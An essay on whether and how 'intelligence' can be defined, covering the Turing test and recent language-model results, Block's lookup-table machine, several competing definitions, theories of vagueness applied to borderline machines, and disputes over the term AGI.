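In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Turing argued that whether people regard something as intelligent depends as much on their own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. People who can explain and predict its behaviour feel little temptation to call it intelligent. Two people might therefore disagree about the same machine because one has worked out its rules.

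Halina, in *Kinds of Intelligence*, describes a 1970s arcade game in which customers played tic-tac-toe against a chicken that seldom lost. The chicken had learned to peck a switch when a light flashed, and a computer then chose the move. Because the chicken always went first, the customer could at best tie.

A customer who discovers the light has good reason to stop crediting the chicken, because the chicken isn't choosing the moves. But it is a mistake to deny that something is intelligent merely because we understand how it works. By that reasoning, a complete science of the brain would show that people had never been intelligent. Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* describes how a definition can lead to this mistake. If AI means getting computers to solve problems that only human minds can solve, then a problem stops counting once a computer solves it, and "AI is whatever hasn't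 been done yet".

Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, and in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950) he replaced it with an imitation game. In the first version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. In the usual modern version, the interrogator talks to a machine and a person and has to identify the person.

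Turing's imitation game offers a sufficient condition for thinking but not a necessary one, as Wang points out, so it is not a minimal definition of intelligence. Turing granted that a machine might fail because it thinks very differently from a person, but replied that this objection need not trouble anyone if a machine does play the game well. Failing the game therefore does not show that something cannot think, and the game cannot be used to assess animals that do not type. It still came to dominate discussion of the subject, and Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, complained that few researchers even knew of alternatives to it and its derivatives.

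Machines can now do well at the Turing test. In an experiment that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen first reported in 2025, judges held two typed conversations at once for five minutes, one with a person and one with an AI system, and then said which was the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had been told to play a particular human character. Meta's LLaMa-3.1 reached 56% with the same instructions, which was not reliably different from chance. The published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), reports that three systems reached at least 50% when suitably prompted.

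The weaker systems' results in the 2025 experiment cast doubt on whether the game measures intelligence. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that mostly turns a user's sentences back into questions, passed for human 23% of the time. GPT-4o, which could do far more than ELIZA but had no character to play, passed 21% of the time.

The length of the conversation may also matter. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) reports that GPT-4-Turbo did not pass a test that had no time limit and was designed to follow Turing's instructions as closely as possible. But GPT-4-Turbo was an older model than GPT-4.5, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference came from the longer games.

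Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran the game in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. They expected the judges to identify the model, because models train on relatively little Finnish and because everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of the 36 judges, 17 correctly identified the person, 16 picked the machine and 3 were undecided. With so few judges, people in general could still be right about two times in three. The software also gave the model the length of the person's answer, which removed length as a possible clue.

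In 23 exchanges the judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign that a person was writing, and they were right in only 2. They were right more often than wrong when they relied on a respondent's memories and tastes, or on known weaknesses of language models. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the game tests whether a system can pass as a member of a particular community and does not measure general intelligence. Their results also support Turing's 1948 remark, since the machine did well partly because of the judges' beliefs about machines.

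### A machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued that a machine that could fool the sharpest judges for an hour might still have no intelligence at all. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone types. He described a machine that would have this capacity but would only retrieve stored text.

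To build the machine, programmers list every opening message a judge could type and write one sensible reply to each. They then do the same for every message the judge could type next, and repeat this until they have covered an hour of conversation. The result is a tree of conversations that branches wherever the judge has a choice. When the judge types a message, the machine follows the matching branch and sends the reply stored there.

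The machine never works anything out, but it stays on the subject and refers back to what the judge said half an hour earlier, because the programmers wrote each reply to fit the whole conversation up to that point. Block thought the machine had the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers. A longer test would not expose it, because the programmers could always write a longer tree of replies.

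Wang describes an agent by what it perceives, the internal states it passes through and the actions it takes. A purely behavioural definition compares a machine's perceptions and actions with a person's and ignores the states in between. Block's machine can match a person on both because it differs only in its internal states.

The tree would have to be enormous. Only the judge's messages multiply the branches, because the machine needs just one reply at each point. Suppose that the judge types 100 words in five minutes, which is about 600 characters including spaces. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that English carries roughly one bit of information per letter. In other words, the number of plausible texts about doubles with each extra letter. The number of things the judge might type is then about

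2⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹⁸¹

whereas the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. For an hour at the same speed, the figure is about 10²¹⁶⁷. Both estimates are too low, since a judge may also type nonsense.

In *Intelligent Behaviour*, Coelho Mollo replies that the machine is "nomologically impossible", meaning that the laws of nature rule it out. He also questions how much weight to give people's intuitions about such an outlandish case. Block mostly accepted that nobody could build the machine, but his claim was about the concept of intelligence. If people understand how the machine would work and still refuse to call it intelligent, they must mean more by the word than the ability to reply sensibly.

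Block's argument seems to refute any definition of intelligence based on conversation alone, but it is a much weaker objection to using conversation as evidence of intelligence. A table of all possible conversations could not exist, so anything that converses well at length on any subject must produce its replies in some more compact way. The version of LLaMa-3.1 in Jones and Bergen's experiment has 405 billion weights, which take up around 10¹² bytes, so it cannot have contained such a table. It could still have retrieved particular answers from its training, and five minutes of small talk may not require much else.

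Block's machine also matters for the opposition between instinct and intelligence, because all its responses are built in, as the turtle hatchling's are, yet it is as flexible in conversation as a person. Someone who denies that it is intelligent must therefore object to how it gets its replies, since its conversation is not rigid.

### Three short definitions compared

Wang excludes Block's machine by specifying the conditions under which an intelligent system works. He defines intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system to adapt to its surroundings without sufficient knowledge or resources. A system has sufficient knowledge if it already knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and sufficient resources if it has enough time and memory to run that procedure. Block's machine has both. An intelligent system instead has limited speed and memory, must handle new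 tasks whenever they arrive and under time pressure, and cannot restrict what those tasks are about.

Wang uses "adaptation" to mean a change that happens within a single system's lifetime and depends on the system's experience. This excludes natural selection, which changes a species. A system that adjusts sensibly in light of its past has adapted even if the future turns out differently and it does worse.

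Wang describes the opposite of intelligence as "having a constant and invariant ability", which people usually call instinct in animals and computation in computers. Instinct can be better than intelligence when the surroundings hardly change, because it's simpler and more efficient. If they change unpredictably enough, neither works. Hotel lights have made a turtle hatchling's instinctive crawl to the sea less reliable, but the hatchling makes that crawl only once and has little chance to learn from it.

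Wang's definition covers a person and probably a bumblebee that adjusts its foraging route, but not a thermostat or an ordinary sorting program. He intends this, because he thinks most people would not call a sorting program intelligent even though it does its job perfectly.

A language model is harder to classify because in-context learning lets it adjust during a conversation even though its weights don't change. The classification may depend on whether the system being judged is the set of weights or the model together with the conversation.

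A human case suggests that lasting change isn't necessary for intelligence. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form lasting memories of events after brain surgery in 1953. He could still converse and reason, and he scored above average on an intelligence test. People did not conclude that he had stopped being intelligent. But he had learned normally for more than twenty years before the operation, and he could still acquire some new motor skills after it.

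Coelho Mollo proposes what he calls a minimal characterisation, although he does not claim to give necessary and sufficient conditions. He looked for features that recur in existing accounts and arrived at four. A system is intelligent if its behaviour is often enough:

- general, or appropriate in a variety of circumstances;
- flexible, or able to change appropriately when circumstances are new or uncertain;
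- goal-directed, or appropriate to goals that the system plausibly has;
- adaptive, or able to change appropriately in light of the system's earlier dealings with the world.

The first three correspond to the contrasts between narrow and general, rigid and flexible, and blind and purposeful behaviour. Coelho Mollo leaves out the contrast between inherited and learned behaviour to avoid favouring systems with one kind of origin. A system's abilities can come from evolution, education or an engineer, provided that the system keeps adjusting to experience.

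His account excludes Deep Blue and AlphaGo, which beat champions at chess and Go. He accepts that they choose moves rationally, but each works in only one kind of task. He also resists saying that bacteria and plants have a little intelligence merely because they process information, since "cognition" already covers that. They could still qualify if their behaviour met the higher standard. He gives no exact threshold for "often enough" and expects borderline cases.

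Applying this account to a language model requires deciding what goals, if any, the model has. Its behaviour is general and flexible, and it adapts within a conversation. But the same helpful answer could come from a system that aims to help, one that aims to win approval, or one that merely continues text as its training favoured. An observer who says that the behaviour suits the model's goals has already assumed that it has some.

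In *On the Definition of Intelligence*, a preprint released in July 2025, Ng (2025) offers a shorter and much broader definition: intelligence is the ability, given examples of a concept, to generate examples of the same concept. The concept can be abstract. For example, someone who starts with a horse and comes up with a car has produced another means of transport.

Ng also states the definition mathematically. Let S be a set of genuine drawings in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio, and let Ŝ be a set that a model produces from them. Each judge *f* in a group F gives every drawing a score between 0 and 1. A rule σ, such as taking the average, turns each judge's scores for a set into a single number. The gap between the sets is

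Δ(S, Ŝ) = sup over *f* in F of |σ(*f*(S)) − σ(*f*(Ŝ))|

Here "sup" means, roughly, the largest gap that any judge finds. The model is ε-intelligent about the concept if this gap is no greater than a chosen tolerance, ε. If the most discerning judge gives the genuine drawings an average score of 0.90 and the model's drawings 0.86, the gap is 0.04 and the model passes at a tolerance of 0.05. The Turing test is a special case in which human replies are the concept and interrogators are the judges.

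Ng accepts some surprising consequences. A calculus program is highly intelligent about calculus, and a system that memorises all its answers can be intelligent too. So can a company that keeps making products that fit its brand, or a species that produces offspring. Ng treats the efficiency of learning, which is central to François Chollet's definition, as a separate matter. Ng argues that intelligence does not require learning, and cites a language model with fixed weights and no randomness as "clearly incapable of learning". Ng overlooks in-context learning, which such a model can still do.

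A more serious problem is that the formula does not require the output to be new. A good photocopier given ten Ghibli drawings produces ten more that the judges can hardly distinguish from them, so the gap is close to zero. It does equally well with any concept whose examples fit on paper, so by this definition it is intelligent and fairly general. Ng could require the output to be new, but would then have to specify how new. Judging whether someone has solved a new problem or repeated an old solution is already much of the difficulty in defining intelligence.

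The table gives a rough verdict for each definition on several cases.

| Case | Wang | Coelho Mollo | Ng |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle hatchling | No | No | Yes, at reaching the sea |
| Thermostat | No | No | Yes, at holding a temperature |
| Bumblebee on its round | Probably | Borderline | Yes, at finding routes |
| Chess program with a fixed procedure | No | No, too narrow | Yes, at chess |
| Block's machine | No | Yes by its behaviour, though he sets the case aside | Yes, at conversation |
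| Language model with fixed weights | Disputed | Depends on its goals | Yes, for many concepts |
| Photocopier | No | No | Yes, for anything on paper |
| Person | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ng's definition fails the test for a minimal definition because it counts some clearly unintelligent things as intelligent. Wang's and Coelho Mollo's definitions both classify the hatchling, the thermostat and the person correctly, but they can classify Block's machine differently. Getting the clear cases right is therefore not enough to single out one correct definition.

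### The case against defining the word

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, called defining intelligence "not very fruitful" for AI and cognitive science in his 1983 note *Defining intelligence*. He thought the field should instead identify many separate intellectual mechanisms and analyse each one. His examples included searching through possible moves, recognising patterns, learning from experience and drawing conclusions that new information may force one to withdraw. Every program of the time had only a few of these mechanisms, and he expected researchers had yet to discover others.

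McCarthy thought research on people posed a difficulty for this approach. Psychologists had spent decades trying to identify separate human abilities, but he believed a single general factor explained almost all the differences in test scores. The general factor usually explains closer to half. In any case, a common factor would not show that people use only one mechanism. The same people might do well on many tests because they had several good mechanisms, just as healthy people tend to have both good hearts and good lungs.

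He sketched a rough definition anyway, in which an intelligent entity is good at understanding what it observes or is told about its situation, and good at deciding what to do, assuming it has goals. He put words such as "understanding" and "goals" in quotation marks because he thought these concepts had to be explained in terms of one another and could be connected with behaviour only as a group. He compared this to physics, which does not define a charmed quark by a procedure for detecting one. If he was right, no short list of behavioural tests could define intelligence, though tests could still provide evidence of it.

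Language models have complicated McCarthy's advice. One network acquired many abilities together in pretraining, without its developers first analysing reasoning, communication and pattern recognition separately and building a mechanism for each. Researchers now build the network first and then have to discover what mechanisms it contains. McCarthy's advice about what to study may still be good, even though engineers made progress in a different order.

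Halina reaches a similar conclusion from the study of animals. She rejects what she calls the Standard View, which divides organisms into intelligent ones that use abilities such as imagination and causal reasoning, and unintelligent ones that rely on innate programs and associative learning (linking events that occur together). She argues that innate tendencies and associative learning support flexible behaviour, so finding either in an animal does not show that it lacks intelligence. Her argument also counts against Wang's use of instinct as the opposite of intelligence, at least for classifying whole animals.

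Halina concludes that "intelligence" is an umbrella term. Researchers can use it to refer to a broad class of phenomena, but it's too general for detailed scientific work and can't be defined precisely across species. She recommends studying specific capacities, such as learning and problem solving, and treating intelligent behaviour as having many dimensions. She also recommends looking for signatures of a process, such as characteristic mistakes, instead of only asking whether the animal succeeds. With the arcade chicken, for example, an experimenter could turn off the light and see whether the bird still chose good moves.

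This is good advice for scientists, and a detailed profile of what a machine can do would often be more useful than a verdict on whether it is intelligent. But people also use the word to make decisions. As Halina notes, beliefs about whether an animal is intelligent often affect how people think they should treat it, and some scientists and philosophers cite chimpanzees' cognitive abilities when they argue that chimpanzees should be legal persons. A judge deciding such a case cannot leave the question open just because "intelligence" is too general a word for science.

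## Why clear extremes do not give a boundary

Wang's and Coelho Mollo's definitions agree about the thermostat and the person, yet they can disagree about a machine in between. It is tempting to think that the clear cases must settle the others. If a thermostat isn't intelligent and a person is, the line between them has to fall somewhere, and a careful enough look should find it. The following argument suggests that looking will not find it:

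1. Some things are clearly intelligent, such as an adult solving a new problem, and some clearly are not, such as a thermostat or a fertilised egg.
2. A series of small changes joins a clear non-case to a clear case.
3. No single change in the series seems to turn something that isn't intelligent into something that is.
4. So nobody can find the boundary by inspecting the series.

Every adult has been through such a series. A fertilised egg has no nerve cells and solves no problems. About 11,000 days later it has become a woman of 29 who can work out how an unfamiliar lock opens. She became intelligent somewhere along the way, but nobody could name the day, and knowing more about her childhood would not help. Pretraining produces a similar series in a machine, because an engineer could save a copy of the network after each small change to the weights. The first copy produces gibberish and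 the last can solve puzzles, but neighbouring copies usually behave almost identically. (People dispute whether the last copy is intelligent, so the human series is the better example.)

The argument concludes only that inspection will not reveal a boundary. It leaves open whether there is one.

### From a gradual series to a paradox

A slightly stronger version of the argument leads to an absurd result. Suppose that no single day actually makes the difference, instead of merely that none seems to. Let N(*d*) mean that the human *d* days after conception is not yet intelligent. Then:

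N(1)

For every *d*, if N(*d*) then N(*d* + 1)

Therefore N(11,000)

If we apply the middle line 10,999 times, we conclude that the woman of 29 is not intelligent. This is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap and usually credited to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. In the original version, one grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding one grain never turns something that isn't a heap into a heap, so a million grains do not make a heap either.

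According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the sorites argument needs an ordered series in which neighbours differ only slightly, and a word that applies at one end but not the other. The order must depend on something that affects whether the word applies, as height does for "tall". The stages of growing up meet these conditions for the word "intelligent".

The middle line must be false. The logician George Boolos, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, noticed that a premise of this kind is absurd even before anyone works through the series, because it directly implies that if a human is not intelligent one day after conception, she is not intelligent 11,000 days after. But if the premise is false, then in standard logic she was not intelligent on one particular day and was intelligent the next, which most people find nearly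 as hard to believe.

There can be a real difference between the egg and the woman, or between a thermostat and a person, without a sharp boundary between them. One day makes very little difference to what a child can do, but 11,000 of those small differences add up to everything that distinguishes an adult from an egg. Reasoning one day at a time that the woman is no more intelligent than the egg leaves out this accumulation. The same reasoning can also be used to argue that the egg is intelligent, by starting from the woman and taking away one day at a time, so it supports neither conclusion.

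A word without a boundary can still carry information, as Égré (2026) explains in *Vagueness*. Suppose that people's thresholds for calling a man tall cluster around 180 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 5. Then about 2% of speakers would apply the word "tall" to a man of 170 centimetres, 50% to a man of 180, and 98% to a man of 190. If a listener thinks a man is equally likely to be any of these three heights, and then hears him called tall, the listener should change the probabilities from a third each to about 2%, 33% and 65%, without ruling out any of the heights.

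"Intelligent" works the same way. Someone who hears that a new colleague is intelligent learns something useful about how the colleague will handle unfamiliar work, even though speakers differ about where to draw the line.

### Vagueness of degree and vagueness of combination

If intelligence were a matter of degree, like height, people could say how intelligent a machine is without first deciding whether it is intelligent. John Vastola (2025), in an essay for the blog *Theories of Intelligence*, recommends roughly this approach. He sees no good place for a threshold and no use for one, and accepts that even single cells are then intelligent to some extent. He borrows a comparison from the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. Between 1903 and 1905, the Wright brothers went from flights of hundreds of feet to flights of tens of miles, and nobody had to define flying to see the improvement.

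The comparison works because the Wrights' flights can be ranked by distance. Vastola also quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who asks how people would react to an "athletic quotient" supposed to predict the winner of every Olympic event. A weightlifter and a gymnast are both superb athletes, but neither is obviously more athletic, because athleticism consists of several abilities.

In *Philosophy of Language* (1964), the philosopher William Alston distinguished two kinds of vagueness. A word has vagueness of degree if it has no sharp cut-off along one scale, as with "tall". It has vagueness of combination if it has several criteria and no rule for how many, or which, are enough. His example was "religion", whose criteria include belief in supernatural beings, ritual, prayer and a moral code. According to *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Alston held that a practice that meets all the criteria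 is a religion and one that meets none is not, but if it meets only a middling number, the word neither applies nor fails to apply. For instance, some forms of Buddhism give gods little or no role, and learning more about what Buddhists believe would not settle whether a religion must have gods.

Égré traces the idea back to the philosopher Arthur Burks in 1946, and gives "intelligent" as an example of a word that leaves open which qualities matter and how to combine them. "Intelligent" is also vague in degree. One dog learns a trick in five tries and another in fifty, but no number of tries separates clever dogs from the rest. The problem of combining qualities arises with Henry Molaison, who could reason and converse but not form lasting memories of events. His opposite would remember every lesson perfectly but be unable to solve any problem that differed from the ones taught. Each has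 an ability that people expect of intelligence and lacks another. Testing them more precisely would not show which ability matters more.

"Instinctive" has both kinds of vagueness too. Lloyd Morgan's moorhen illustrates vagueness of degree. It had never practised diving, but its first dive drew on two months of swimming. Other birds might have practised movements closer and closer to a dive, with no obvious point at which the dive would stop being unlearned. A male chaffinch illustrates vagueness of combination. His song is fixed in form and typical of his species, but he has to hear other chaffinches to develop it properly. People can reasonably disagree about whether the song is instinctive, depending on whether they associate instinct with fixed, species-wide behaviour or with the absence of learning.

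### A worked example

A simple model shows how vagueness of combination produces borderline cases. Suppose that intelligence has only these five criteria, and that each system either meets a criterion or does not:

| System | Keeps what it learns | Solves new kinds of problem | Works out steps in advance | Handles many unrelated tasks | Acts without anyone setting a task | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
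| Thermostat | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| Chess program with a fixed procedure | No | No | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| Bumblebee | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| Language model with fixed weights | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
| Orangutan | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 4 |
| Person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |

Several of the model's entries are disputable assumptions. Now suppose that a system is intelligent if it meets at least *k* of the criteria, and that people's use of the word allows *k* to be 2, 3 or 4. The orangutan and the person count as intelligent at every allowed threshold, and the thermostat and the chess program at none. The bumblebee counts only if *k* is 2, and the language model only if *k* is 2 or 3. The bumblebee and the language model are therefore borderline cases, even though everyone using the model agrees on every entry in the table.

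So far the criteria have all counted equally, but one person may care most about lasting learning and another about breadth. To allow for this, each criterion now gets a weight between 0.5 and 2, with the five weights adding up to 5. A system's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets. The permitted thresholds are still 2, 3 and 4.

If handling many unrelated tasks has a weight of 2 and each of the other criteria 0.75, the orangutan's score falls from 4 to 3, so it no longer meets the strictest threshold. (Any weight above 1 for that criterion would put it below that threshold.) If working out steps in advance has the weight of 2 instead, the chess program's score rises from 1 to 2, so it meets the most lenient threshold. These changes raise the number of borderline systems from two to four, out of six. Only the thermostat, which always scores 0, and the person, who always scores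 5, keep the same verdict throughout.

Varying the weights can also reverse the order of the systems. With equal weights, the language model scores 3 and the bumblebee 2. But if keeping what it learns and acting without a set task each have a weight of 1.5, the bumblebee scores 3 and the language model 2. People who disagree about the weights can therefore disagree about which system is more intelligent, even if they agree on a threshold. Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. The orangutan meets every criterion that the bumblebee meets and two more, so it always scores higher.

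The model is too precise in at least one respect, because it specifies exactly which thresholds people's use of the word permits. Someone could ask why *k* may be 4 but not 5. Philosophers call this problem higher-order vagueness, and the usual example is twilight. It is unclear whether twilight belongs to the day or the night, and also unclear when twilight begins. The group of borderline machines probably has no sharp boundary either.

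### What a borderline machine is, according to each theory

Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, lists epistemicism, supervaluationism and the degree theory of truth among the most popular theories of vagueness. Each gives a different account of the language model in the example.

Epistemicists think that "intelligent" has a sharp boundary that nobody can find. On their view, one threshold and one set of weights are correct, so the language model either is intelligent or isn't. According to Timothy Williamson, a leading epistemicist, how people use a word fixes its boundary, but in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. He also argues that a person who happened to classify a case close to the boundary correctly would still not know the answer, because the boundary could easily have fallen on the other side of the case and the person would have given the same verdict.

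This view keeps standard logic intact and solves the paradox, because the woman really did cross the threshold on one particular day. But it's hard to see how the loose habits of millions of speakers could set an exact threshold when none of them had one in mind.

Supervaluationists deny that there is a hidden fact. Kit Fine developed a version of this view in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975). In his version, a vague word has many precisifications, which are admissible ways of making it exact. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. In the example with equal weights, each permitted value of *k* is a precisification. "The language model is intelligent" is true for two of them and false for the third, so it is neither true nor false overall. But "either the language model is intelligent or it isn't" is true, because it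 holds for all three.

The theory also preserves some connections between borderline cases. With equal weights, "if the bumblebee is intelligent, so is the language model" is true on every threshold, though neither half is true by itself. If the weights can vary, the sentence is no longer true. The main problem with the theory is that it also makes "there is a day on which she became intelligent" true, because there is such a day on every precisification, even though it is not true of any particular day that she became intelligent then. Many philosophers find the claim that there is such a day hard to distinguish from the sharp boundary that supervaluationists reject.

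On a degree theory, the sentence about the language model is partly true. One simple measure of how intelligent a system is would be the share of permitted thresholds it passes, which is 2/3 for the language model and 1/3 for the bumblebee. The paradox then disappears because each step in the series loses a little truth, and the losses add up.

But the numbers need a justification, and in this example they depend entirely on the chosen thresholds and weights. Under the usual rules, "the language model is intelligent and it isn't" is also true to degree 1/3, which seems too high for a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the sorites adds a difficulty that matters more for intelligence. Degrees of truth put every case in a single order, but two reddish patches may differ in hue and brightness so that neither is redder than the other. The bumblebee and the language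 model seem to differ in a similar way, so that neither is more intelligent than the other.

The theories disagree about what a borderline case is, but they have similar practical consequences. Under any of them, an observer who knew all the facts about a borderline machine would still not be entitled to call it simply intelligent or simply not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on vagueness gives the example of a ferry that is a borderline case of "seaworthy". Its owner does not know that the ferry is seaworthy and is not free to believe that it is. The sensible response is to find out about the hull and the engines, and use that information to decide whether to sail.

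Before giving up on a verdict, though, people need to check that they know the facts. That article distinguishes relative borderline cases, which some method of inquiry could settle, from absolute ones, which nothing could. Murder investigations used to stall when a suspect had an identical twin, until detectives learned that identical twins have different fingerprints. Many disputes about language models are also relative borderline cases. It may be hard to tell whether a model worked out the answer to a puzzle or was trained on it, but a search of the pretraining data could settle the question. Calling the case "vague" would only discourage people from searching.

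### What vagueness alone does not explain

Vagueness explains why a word has no sharp boundary, but not why people also fail to find a condition that all the clear cases share. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what board games, card games, ball games and the Olympic Games have in common. Some involve competition, but patience does not, and some depend on luck rather than skill. He found only overlapping similarities, which he compared to the resemblances among members of a family.

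In the worked example, if *k* is 4, any two intelligent systems share at least three criteria, yet no criterion is necessary, since a system can lack any one of the five and still qualify. If *k* is 2, the bumblebee and the language model are both intelligent although they share none of the criteria. So failing to find a common condition does not show that people have been careless or that the word is meaningless. However, family resemblance offers little help with a new machine, because everything resembles everything else in some respect and someone still has to decide which resemblances count.

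In his 1945 paper "Verifiability", the philosopher Friedrich Waismann imagined something that looked and behaved like a cat but later grew to a gigantic size, and a metal that passed every test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation. People would not know whether to call the first a cat or the second gold, though neither word had caused such trouble before. No rule for using a word could cover every unforeseen case. Waismann called this feature of words "open texture" and distinguished it from vagueness, which people can remove by making the rules more exact.

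This fits the arrival of language models better than ordinary vagueness does. Until recently, anyone who could discuss any subject had also grown up, had a body and could remember the previous week. Speakers had no reason to decide which of these traits mattered to intelligence, because they always occurred together. Nor did anyone need a word for what pretraining does, since no animal could learn for a lifetime and then be copied exactly thousands of times. Existing usage may therefore contain no answer, even a vague one, to whether pretraining is more like an education or an inheritance.

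Neither Wittgenstein nor Waismann explains why people argue so hard about the answer, when hardly anyone cares whether patience is a game. In "Essentially Contested Concepts" (1956), W. B. Gallie discussed words such as "art" and "democracy", which both describe something complex and praise it. Rival groups weigh the parts differently, and each claims its own version is the proper one. Each group wants the approval that goes with the existing word, so they don't settle the matter by adopting separate words.

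"Intelligent" is a term of praise, and calling an ability "mere instinct" belittles it, so Gallie's account seems to apply at least in part. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, in *Unsocial Intelligence*, find that definitions of AGI rest on incompatible values and assumptions. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) does not define AGI, because the dispute over the term's meaning is one of the paper's subjects. Gallie also hoped that competition between rival versions of a concept would improve it. That is doubtful for AGI, since a developer can gain from a definition that its own product meets.

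### Banning the word

It would help to know which of these disputes are only about words. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a test in "Verbal Disputes" (2011), in which the people arguing stop using the disputed word and try to state their disagreement without it. If they still disagree about something that was part of the original argument, the dispute was not merely verbal, but if they find nothing left to disagree about, it probably was.

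In a standard example from William James, a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves to keep the tree between them. People argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if the phrase means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Once the people arguing describe his path in these terms, they have nothing left to disagree about.

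The dispute about the bumblebee disappears in the same way once both people agree on how it improves its route. In disputes about language models, people usually disagree about facts too. One person may expect a model to solve problems unlike anything in its training while the other expects it to fail, and they can test that without using the word "intelligent".

Arguments over AGI often mix disagreements about the word with disagreements about what AI can do. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, says that people can call Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic released in early 2026, an AGI if they want. He then describes what matters to him without using the word. AI was superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others, he says, and employers would not yet prefer an AI to a human for almost any job. Someone who accepted that description and still called the model an AGI would disagree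 with him only about the word.

But there may also be a factual disagreement. In early 2026, a post in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence rejected a claim by Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI or at least met OpenAI's definition. That definition requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Ball and his critics could disagree about whether the model did so even if they stopped using the term "AGI". They might then find that they were using "outperform" differently and have to repeat the test for that word.

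Chalmers recognised that the test may not work for some very basic words. If people can't restate their disagreement without such a word, that would not show that the dispute is verbal. He suggested that "ought" might be one of these words. "Intelligent" does not seem to be, since people can describe so many abilities without it. Even a merely verbal dispute can matter if a law gives rights to whatever the word covers.

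### When inquiry sharpens a word

Philosophers can also be too quick to decide that a question has no answer. A snake's tail begins where its rib cage ends, yet people ask where it begins as though the question were obviously pointless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to warn against abandoning an inquiry early. It adds that many physicists stopped asking whether heat is the absence of cold, or cold the absence of heat, after Ernst Mach ridiculed the question as indeterminate.

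Temperature is the most encouraging precedent. In the seventeenth century, people knew that fire was hot and ice was cold, but thermometer makers marked their scales using reference points as imprecise as the melting of butter. Better reference points did not solve the problem. If a maker marks a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer at the freezing and boiling points of water, then divides the space between into 100 equal parts, the alcohol thermometer reads only about 44 when the mercury one reads 50, and nobody could tell which was right just by comparing them.

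Physicists solved the problem gradually. In the eighteenth century, Joseph Black showed that melting ice absorbs heat without getting warmer, so physicists had to split the everyday idea of heat into two quantities, heat and temperature. In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same kind agreed with one another, and preferred the kinds that did. Starting in 1848, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined a temperature scale that did not depend on any particular substance. The resulting concept appeared in exact laws that predicted new results, which gave physicists a reason beyond convenience to accept it.

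This shows that a concept that starts out vague need not stay vague. Researchers might find that apparently separate abilities depend on one measurable quantity, or that they have to split "intelligence" into separate concepts, as physicists did with heat. But the physicists' different instruments, once corrected, agreed closely over a wide range. Scores on different mental tests are much more loosely correlated, even in people.

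An exact temperature scale did not provide a boundary between hot and cold. A bath at 38 degrees is hot to some people and merely warm to others, and a thermometer cannot show which of them is right. Similarly, if there were an exact measure of intelligence, people could know a machine's score and still disagree about whether to call it intelligent. A natural boundary would require something more, such as a sudden change in how a system works at some point on the scale, as happens when water freezes.

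When clear extremes leave the boundary open, someone has to decide where it goes. In 2006 astronomers voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. This was an explication, like zoologists' decision to stop counting whales as fish. The astronomers changed the meaning of the word rather than discovering that Pluto had never been a planet in the old sense.

### Whether disagreement about AGI means that it is near

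*Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near*, a post published on the forum LessWrong in January 2025, argues that people disagree so much about whether AGI has arrived because AI is already so close to it that the term no longer helps. The post compares AGI to a holiday in New York. Travellers who live far away easily agree that they are going to New York, and buy their tickets. As they get closer, they have to decide whether they meant the state or the city, and then which theatre and which seats.

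Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, explains the same pattern more fully. She describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The differences between them hardly mattered when every AI system was far from all of them, and might not have mattered later if machines had improved evenly at everything. But machines became very good at some things while remaining poor at others, so they satisfied some definitions long before others. Similarly, the language model in the worked example meets three of the criteria and misses two.

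A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that people also disagree heavily about what the Second Coming of Christ will look like, and nobody should infer from this that it is about to happen. In other words, a confused concept would produce disagreement whether or not the thing was near. Another commenter replied with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let P be the probability that AGI has arrived before anyone considers the disagreement, and let C stand for the existence of widespread disagreement. Then

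P(AGI | C) = 1 / (1 + V × (1 − P) / P), where V = P(C | no AGI) / P(C | AGI)

V compares how likely the disagreement would be without AGI and with it. The commenter assumed that V is small, because people hardly argue about a vaguely described event while it is still far off.

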